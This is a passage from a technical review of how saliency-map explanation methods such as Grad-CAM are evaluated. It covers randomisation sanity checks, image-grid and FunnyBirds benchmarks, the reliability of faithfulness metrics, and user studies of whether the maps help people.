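Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One revision, Smooth MPRT, reduces the advantage of noisy maps by making 50 copies of an image with slight pixel noise and averaging their maps before comparing the trained and random networks. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that trained early layers cannot preserve the pattern.

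Averaging made the plain gradient's maps more similar before and after randomisation, so noise had made them score better than they should have. Guided backpropagation's results barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore biased the original test, but most of the gap remained after averaging.

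The other revision, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into the bins of a histogram and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of values in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy when random weights replace all the trained ones. If a map's values fall equally into two bins, its entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If the random network's map fills four bins equally, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is (1.39 − 0.69)/0.69, or 1.

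Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods in this way, and none was best across all the networks and datasets. The score avoids SSIM's problem with noise, but it ignores position because it is calculated from a histogram of the map's values. If randomisation moved a patch of heat from the cat to the wall without altering its values, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be zero, even though the map would now highlight the wall instead of the cat.

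A simpler improvement is to add a control. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains forecasts by graph-based models of the earth system, compares the trained network's map with maps from five random networks, and compares the random networks' maps with one another. The second comparison shows how much similarity the architecture and the input produce without training. Trained and random maps were always less alike than two random maps, so training had moved the maps away from what the architecture alone would give. Researchers could use the same control for image classifiers.

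### What passing leaves open

Some papers treat a pass as evidence of much more than dependence on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of its image classifier, found a low correlation with the original maps, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". *CAMERAS* presents its pass as proof that its sharper maps have not lost their "sanity", and conjectures that the maps will always pass if they come only from the network's signals and simple interpolation.

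A program that used the network's weights to seed a pattern of random dots would also pass the weight test. A CAM-type method that ignores the class could pass too. Eigen-CAM's map changes when the earlier layers become random, but it is the same for every class. Passing therefore establishes neither class discrimination nor faithfulness. Grad-CAM's map changes under randomisation, yet Grad-CAM also put heat on animals in the dead zone.

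### Image grids and disconnected networks

Image grids provide a stricter test, because the experimenter knows roughly where the heat should be. The experimenter picks several images that the network classifies confidently, each of a different class, and tiles them into one picture. The score for a class is the share of positive heat that lies in its cell. A uniform map scores 25% on a 2-by-2 grid and 11% on a 3-by-3 grid. Unlike a single-object photograph, a grid penalises a method that gives the same map for every class.

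The score still assumes that the network's evidence for a class comes only from that class's cell. If one cell holds a boat and its neighbour holds a duck on a lake, the lake may raise the network's output for "boat". A faithful map for "boat" would then lose points for marking the lake.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this ambiguity by cutting connections within the network. In their strictest setting, the network processes each cell separately, and each class score depends on one cell alone. Heat in any other cell is therefore wrong, even if its content looks relevant. In a milder setting, the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the classification layers are restricted, so a little information can cross the borders between cells.

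In the strict setting, Grad-CAM can highlight a cell that has no effect on the class score. Suppose two cells of a 2-by-2 grid contain the same picture of a dog, only the top-left cell is connected to the dog score, and the other two cells activate none of the relevant channels. The gradients are zero in the unconnected cells, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients into one weight per channel and applies that weight to every cell. The two dogs have identical feature maps, so they get identical heat, and Grad-CAM scores 50% instead of the correct 100%. HiResCAM and LayerCAM, which do not average the gradients, score 100%.

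Rao and colleagues' results fit this calculation. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM located the right cell well on ordinary grids but did worse once the other cells were disconnected. LayerCAM did not have this problem. At earlier layers, Grad-CAM did poorly in every setting. They also found that part of Grad-CAM's usual lead over methods such as integrated gradients came from the choice of layer. The gap narrowed when the other methods, normally computed at the pixels, also used the last convolutional layer.

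### Pasted objects and synthetic questions

BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim proposed in 2019, uses images of an object, such as a dog, pasted onto a scene, such as a bamboo forest. Each image has a label for the object and another for the scene. One network learns to name the objects and another the scenes, both from the same images. The dog should affect the object network's output more, so one of BAM's scores is the heat on the dog in the object network's map minus the heat on it in the scene network's map. A method that highlights any conspicuous object would score near zero. Yang and Kim found that some methods were much more likely than others to highlight irrelevant regions.

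This score is fairly safe because it assumes only that the scene network relies on the dog less than the object network does. The scene network may still use the dog to some extent.

CLEVR-XAI (Arras, Osman and Samek) uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids. A network answers questions such as "What colour is the small metal sphere?", and the software that drew the scene supplies an exact mask for every object. One score is the share of the positive heat inside the mask. Another is the proportion of the N hottest pixels that fall inside the mask, where N is the number of pixels in the mask. If the mask has 100 pixels and 70 of the 100 hottest lie within it, that score is 0.7.

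Grad-CAM was among the weaker methods on this benchmark. Its coarse grid is a handicap on small objects, so its score reflects resolution as much as whether it highlighted the right object. Scoring against the mask also assumes that the network relies only on the masked object. To find the small metal sphere, a network may have to check that the other spheres are large or made of rubber, and a faithful map could mark them as well.

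### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a benchmark of cartoon-like bird images in which the experimenter can delete evidence without damaging the picture. Each bird has one of 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 6 of wings and 9 of tail. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 chosen at random serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

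The software removes a beak by redrawing the scene without it. This leaves no black patch, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on images like the altered one. For those training images, every species that matches the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

Hesse and colleagues add up a map's heat over each part and use the totals in three groups of tests:

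- Completeness measures whether the map marks enough parts. Keeping only those parts should preserve the prediction, deleting them should change it, and they should include a set that is sufficient to identify the species. A further score penalises a map for marking parts or background objects that hardly affect the network.
- Correctness measures whether the order of the totals matches the order of the drops in class score when each part disappears.
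- Contrastivity measures whether the map depends on the class in the right way.

Correctness is the average of (1 + ρ)/2 over the images, where ρ is the rank correlation between the map's ranking of the parts and their ranking by the effect of deleting them. Suppose deleting the beak lowers the model's score most, followed by the wings, tail, feet and eyes, while the map ranks them wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so ρ is 0.8 and correctness is 0.9. A random order gives a correctness of 0.5 on average, so 0.6 would be poor.

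To test contrastivity, Hesse and colleagues pick two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. One might share its beak and tail, and the other its wings and feet. The map for the first species should then be hotter on the beak and tail than the map for the second, and cooler on the wings and feet. They count only images where deleting these parts affects the two class scores as expected, so this is one of the few tests of class discrimination in which the experimenter has also confirmed which parts the network used.

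Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Grad-CAM and RISE, both coarse methods, tended to give incomplete maps. The researchers suggest that this may be due to poor localisation and the small size of the parts. Grad-CAM seemed to work better on the two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, than on a vision transformer.

All the methods were weak on correctness. The maps often highlighted the important parts but did not reliably show which mattered most. For coarse maps, adding up the heat over each part may contribute to this problem, because a smooth blob puts more total heat on a large wing than on a small eye even if the eye matters more.

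In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) include FunnyBirds among their tests of faithfulness, along with deletion tests on photographs. Their method finds nameable features, such as a yellow beak, and combines a map of each feature with relevance scores from the network. They report that it consistently outperforms earlier saliency methods across their evaluations.

FunnyBirds suits *ConEx* particularly well. Its scores depend on the heat over nameable parts, and *ConEx* builds its maps from such parts. *ConEx* also weights each feature by how far the class probability falls when the feature's region is blanked out, and the FunnyBirds correctness score compares heat with the fall in class score when a part is removed. A high score would show that *ConEx* estimates the effect of removing a part well, but not that it would have the same advantage when the evidence is a texture or blur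 with no name. Hesse and colleagues themselves advise caution in comparing different types of explanation and doubt that a single score is enough.

### Whether networks use planted evidence as intended

A network may use only part of a planted cue, or none of it. In FunnyBirds, the tail and wings come in 54 combinations, and there are only 50 species. For roughly 40% of the species, no other species would have the same tail and wings, so a network could identify them without using the beak, eyes or feet. A saliency map that left those parts blank might then be correct.

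Hesse and colleagues allow for this. Their completeness test accepts any sufficient set of parts, leaves out misclassified birds, and assumes that a network with nearly perfect accuracy must use at least one such set. The correctness test measures each part's effect directly, so it needs no assumption about which parts the network should use. It does assume that parts act separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of a real network. If either the tail or the wings were enough for the network to identify a bird, the test would treat both as unimportant.

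The assumption that a network uses the intended part of the image is less certain when its accuracy is low. Yona and Greenfeld's digit networks were right 99% of the time, so they had almost certainly learned to use the intended shape. Their network for paired photographs was right about 77% of the time. Guessing among five classes would give 20%, so the network must have learned something about the intended half of the picture, but it could still have used the other half in some images.

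Tests with disconnected networks do not require inferring what the network learned, because a cell without a connection cannot influence the score. However, they identify only heat that must be wrong, which is heat on the disconnected cells. If the connected cell shows a dog on grass, the test cannot determine whether the heat belongs on the dog or on the grass.

### From built cases to ordinary photographs

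Tiled images, pasted dogs and cartoon birds differ from the photographs that most classifiers are trained on. Hesse and colleagues point out that grids can be unlike the images a network was trained on, so the test may share the problem that altered images cause for removal scores. They avoid this in FunnyBirds by training on the altered birds, but their results then come from networks trained on cartoons.

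The FunnyBirds researchers tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and their measurements stayed largely the same because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They argue that their findings agree with earlier work on real images. However, taking absolute values slightly worsened integrated gradients on FunnyBirds, while tests that delete single pixels had favoured doing so. The researchers recommend using tests on natural images alongside their own.

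Rankings of methods are the results least likely to hold in other settings. Hesse and colleagues found that the order of the methods changed between networks even on the same birds, and guided backpropagation went from failing to passing when Yona and Greenfeld changed the task. If a ranking changes between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, there is little reason to expect one obtained on cartoons to hold for chest X-rays.

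Grad-CAM marks disconnected cells because it averages the gradients. It can therefore make the same error on photographs with VGG-16, but not at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet. Because the cause is known, a user can judge from the network's design whether this error is possible, without knowing how closely the test images resemble their own.

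## Whether the scores agree with each other and with what helps people

Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of saliency methods changed between networks, even on the same bird pictures. The methods may work better on some networks than on others, but an unreliable score would produce the same pattern. Researchers also have many scores to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and grouped them into 41 kinds.

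An objective score should be repeatable, rank methods in a similar order from one image to the next, agree with other scores of the same property, and rate maps poorly if they contain no information about the network. A score could meet all these conditions and still be invalid, because it might reliably measure something other than faithfulness.

### Treating the scores as psychological tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined removal scores with methods that psychologists use to check their own tests. Psychologists ask, for example, whether different examiners would rank the same people in the same order. In this analogy each image takes the place of an examiner, because it yields its own ranking of the saliency methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the rankings agree:

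α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. If the rankings disagree half as much as random ones would, α is 0.5. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and scored maps for all 10,000 test pictures. They compared the plain gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They used an edge detector as a baseline. They did not include Grad-CAM.

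They used three removal scores. Two measure the average fall in confidence over up to 100 deletions, one starting with the hottest pixels and the other with the coldest. The third is the correlation between a pixel's heat and the change in confidence when only that pixel is altered. They replaced deleted pixels with either the dataset's mean value or a random colour. The table gives α for each combination of score and replacement, with 100 deletions for the first two scores.

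| Score | Mean value, with edge detector | Mean value, without | Random colour, with edge detector | Random colour, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Coldest first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Every value is well below 0.65. The averages over 10,000 images were precise, so a published average can still show which method does better overall on that score, but it is a poor guide to which map to trust for an individual image.

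Including the edge detector raised α in several columns because its rank was more predictable than those of the real methods. So α depends partly on which methods are compared.

The choice of replacement colour also changed the ranking. When the hottest pixels were replaced first, gradient × input was best with the mean value and SHAP was best with random colours. When the coldest pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input came last. An edge detector ignores the network, so its good score is a clear sign that a map can do well on this test without reflecting how the network works. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the edge detector gives low values to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean value removes little that the network could use.

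The choice of fill-in doesn't always matter this much. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests of comparative maps with blur, noise and other alternatives to black pixels, and report that the trends stayed consistent.

Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether the scores agreed on which images had good maps. For a given method, the correlation between the single-pixel score and the hottest-first score ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Even two versions of the hottest-first score, one using mean values and the other random colours, had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

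The correlation between the hottest-first and coldest-first scores was as high as 0.77, for SHAP. A good map should produce a large fall in confidence when the hottest pixels are removed first and a small one when the coldest are. If the team correlated the raw values, as the formulas suggest, a positive correlation means the scores tended to disagree, because images that did well on one tended to do poorly on the other. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed.

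All these results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as a general finding.

A score based on tiled photographs did better. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built each mosaic from two photographs of a target class and two of other classes. Their precision score is the share of positive heat that falls on the target's photographs, so random heat scores about 0.5. They tested eight methods, including Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On ResNet-50, α was 0.88 for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all the ImageNet classes. On VGG-11, a smaller version of VGG-16, α stayed below 0.6.

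Part of this consistency may come from the choice of methods. Integrated gradients scored close to chance, while B-cos, a type of network designed to produce its own maps, did well on precision throughout. Such extremes make a ranking easier to reproduce, as the edge detector did.

The precision score is also easy to game. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with all its heat on a single pixel could get a perfect score. They derived several other metrics from the same mosaics, and these usually ranked the methods differently.

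They also found that different methods can fail on the same images. When the mosaics showed two similar breeds of mountain dog, the scores of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP rose and fell on nearly the same images. A user who checks a Grad-CAM map against a Grad-CAM++ map may therefore find the same mistake in both.

### Comparisons across many methods and metrics

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li et al., 2020) compared methods on faithfulness, localisation, false positives, sensitivity and stability. No method was best on every metric, though Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most.

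In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 17 methods, using 20 metrics. The metrics covered faithfulness, robustness (whether a map is stable under small changes) and complexity (whether it is concise). For images, they used ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial pictures. They also tested three-dimensional data.

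They measured agreement by comparing the spread of a method's ranks across the metrics with the spread of random ranks. On images, the metrics agreed about Score-CAM significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. At the significance level they used, random ranks would pass the test in about 10% of cases. The metrics agreed much more often about some other methods, including expected gradients, which averages gradients over many reference images and came out best overall.

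In one of their examples, Grad-CAM's rank varied widely across the faithfulness metrics. They also reviewed 18 earlier studies and found contradictory verdicts on Grad-CAM.

The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues think the result was wrong. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM maps scored as more complex than most, although they look less noisy and more localised. Metrics can agree because they share a flaw, and these three all treat each pixel separately. One hot cell in a 7-by-7 grid covers 1,024 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, so it scores as more complex than 500 equally hot pixels scattered at random.

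Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, varied the setting instead of the metric. They compared eight methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM itself, on six convolutional networks and four image datasets, deleting either the most important or the least important pixels first. The rankings often differed between networks, datasets and deletion orders, but hardly changed between saved versions of a network from the same training run.

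ROAD was designed partly to make the two deletion orders give the same ranking, but when Duan and colleagues applied it to a wider range of networks and images, it was no more consistent than simple baselines. They suggest combining the rankings from many settings into one, based on how often each method beats each of the others. If one method beats another in three quarters of the settings, their scores differ by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Combining the rankings makes the result less dependent on any one network, but it can't correct an error that affects every setting.

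A method can clearly win on one score but not on others. *COSE* (2023), which combines a map's consistency and sensitivity into one number, ranked Grad-CAM above all other methods in 65% of its settings.

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) observed that researchers knew very little about which metrics duplicate each other. *DocXEval* (2026) provides some evidence, though from models that process documents rather than image classifiers. It found that the rankings from five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other, while those from a sixth correlated moderately, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two other metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, showed no correlation with the rest.

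Metrics that alter the input in similar ways may agree for that reason alone. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, warns that faithfulness metrics share the limitations of explanation methods that also alter the input. For instance, if black patches disrupt a network's predictions, they distort both an occlusion map and the deletion curve used to evaluate it.

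Some disagreement is reasonable because the metrics test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces it to three choices: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine them. For a heatmap, the claim may concern only the order of the regions or also how much heat each one has. The comparison may be with a black patch, a blurred patch or a rival class. Averaging the results over images gives a few bad failures less weight than reporting the worst case does. Researchers who make these choices differently can disagree without any of them being mistaken, provided that they say what they tested.

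### Grad-CAM against its refinements

Grad-CAM's rank against its refinements changes from test to test. Grad-CAM++ usually has the lower average drop, but it put more heat in the dead zone that the network could not use. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM++ covered the annotated boxes better at a shared threshold, but a smaller share of its heat than of Grad-CAM's lay on the object in the ResNet-50 test by Nishankar and colleagues. When Poppi and colleagues added a penalty for broad maps, Grad-CAM moved ahead on three of the six networks.

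Much of this could be because Grad-CAM++ tends to give broader maps. Which of the two methods ranks higher would then depend on whether the score penalises missing evidence or extra heat more heavily.

Score-CAM has a more consistent advantage on average drop, a metric that resembles the way it computes its weights. Its lead was small in the dead-zone test and disappeared in some papers that measured energy-based pointing.

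The comparison with HiResCAM is clearer for networks with one fully connected layer and no pooling before it. On these networks, HiResCAM provably reproduces the contributions to the class score exactly, regardless of its removal score. There is no such proof for other networks, including the breast-scan transformer.

### Trust and preference

Even a perfectly faithful map may not help anyone. A doctor may want to find a mistake, an engineer may want to predict how a network will behave on new pictures, and a customer may only want reassurance. A map is useful to the extent that it helps a person do such a task better.

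Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps help people recognise the better of two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose mean average precision on PASCAL VOC was 79.09% and 69.20% respectively. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that people could not judge the networks by their predictions. Fifty-four crowd workers saw one map from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and 2 meant clearly more.

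The workers favoured the more accurate network with both kinds of map, but more strongly with Guided Grad-CAM (an average rating of 1.27) than with guided backpropagation (1.00).

The study compared only two networks, so it had in effect one correct answer, VGG-16. Workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked cleaner. Guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable image even for a network with random weights, so a clean map may reflect the network's design more than its accuracy. A stronger test would include pairs in which the less accurate network had the cleaner maps. The workers also never saw plain Grad-CAM heatmaps.

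Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked people to choose between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM maps for 250 images from five ImageNet classes that VGG-16 recognised especially well. For each image, 13 people with no background in the field saw both maps without knowing which was which, and could also answer "same". The team gave each image one point and split it among the three options in proportion to the answers.

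| Answer | Points out of 250 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 109.69 | 43.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.08 | 22.4% |
| Same | 84.23 | 33.7% |

About two thirds of the answers that expressed a preference favoured Grad-CAM++, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that it inspires greater trust in the network. However, participants were asked to select the map that best described the object in the image, which favours maps that cover the whole object. If the network had recognised a snake by its head, a map of the head would have been more faithful but probably less popular. The five classes were also among the easiest for the network, so the study provides little evidence of how people would react to maps of the network's mistakes.

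People can come to trust a network more while getting worse at judging its predictions. Suppose a network is right about 70 of 100 pictures. Without maps, a user accepts 60 of the 70 correct answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The user also rejects the other 15 wrong answers, and so judges 60 + 15 = 75 predictions correctly. With maps, the user accepts 68 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, and rejects only 3 wrong ones. Accepted predictions rise from 75 to 95, but correct judgements fall from 75 to 68 + 3 = 71.

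People can also overestimate how well they understand a model, which is why Fresz and colleagues advise caution even with user studies. In Draelos and Carin's survey, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the object than HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM represented the networks being explained less accurately. Selvaraju and colleagues expect that more faithful visualisations are usually harder to interpret.

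Similarity to human attention doesn't show that a map is accurate either. Selvaraju and colleagues took a network that answers questions about pictures and compared its Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people had looked to answer the same 1,374 questions. The rank correlation was 0.136, which is above chance but weak. A higher correlation would not have made the maps more faithful, since the network may answer correctly using parts of the picture that people don't look at.

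### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues give a more practical example of usefulness, a classifier for telling doctors from nurses. They trained it on the 250 most relevant pictures of each class from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but less well at test time.

After the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, the team found the gender imbalance in the training pictures. They added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network.

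After retraining, accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The maps also changed, and in the examples shown they highlighted a white coat and stethoscope for doctors and short sleeves for a nurse.

The maps plausibly helped the team form the right hypothesis, and retraining on balanced data was a reasonable way to act on it. But nobody tried to solve the same problem without maps. The team could also have found the bias by listing the misclassified pictures or counting the men and women in each class, and many people would suspect gender bias in such a dataset before seeing a heatmap.

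The gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the maps were right. Balancing the pictures could have helped even if the original maps had highlighted the wrong places, and the new pictures may have differed from the old ones in other ways. Editing only the hair or face in a picture would have tested more directly what the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe the 90% as accuracy on "a more balanced test set", so the two figures may not come from the same pictures.

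A controlled experiment would train some networks with a known shortcut and others without one. Two groups of people would then look for the shortcut, one with maps and one with only the predictions. The networks without a shortcut are needed because maps that made people suspicious of every network would lead them to find all the shortcuts but also raise many false alarms.

### What people can do with the maps

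Several later studies gave people a task with a correct answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, asked people to decide whether a network's label for a picture was right. Some participants saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM or another method, while others saw the training pictures most similar to the one they were judging.

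On ImageNet, the maps were no more effective than the similar pictures. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, maps made teams of a person and a network less accurate than the network alone. Automatic scores, including localisation and deletion, correlated poorly with how well the teams performed, so a better deletion score did not reliably indicate a more helpful map.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three methods built into specially designed networks, with nearly 1,000 participants. Explanations tended to make people believe a prediction even when it was wrong, and participants struggled to use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Trust ratings are therefore a flawed measure of an explanation's quality, because they can rise for wrong predictions too.

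Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its decisions on new pictures. Participants first studied examples of its decisions, with or without maps. The experiments involved 1,150 people and tested several methods, including Grad-CAM. Maps could help when a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, but no method gave a clear benefit on a difficult pair of ImageNet classes. One possible reason is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Heat on snow is easy to interpret, but heat on a fox's head could refer to its ears, its colour or the shape of its muzzle.

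The husky classifier's shortcut is easy to see and name, as are the faces in the doctor and nurse case. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts the user does not know about in advance. They trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested several kinds of explanation, including pixel-level methods such as guided backpropagation. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps could also make a network appear to rely on a cue when it did not.

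A coarse Grad-CAM map would have a similar problem with blur. It might correctly highlight the background, but a viewer would be more likely to suspect the trees or the grass than the blur. Finding the real cue would take another experiment, such as sharpening the background and checking whether the class score changes.
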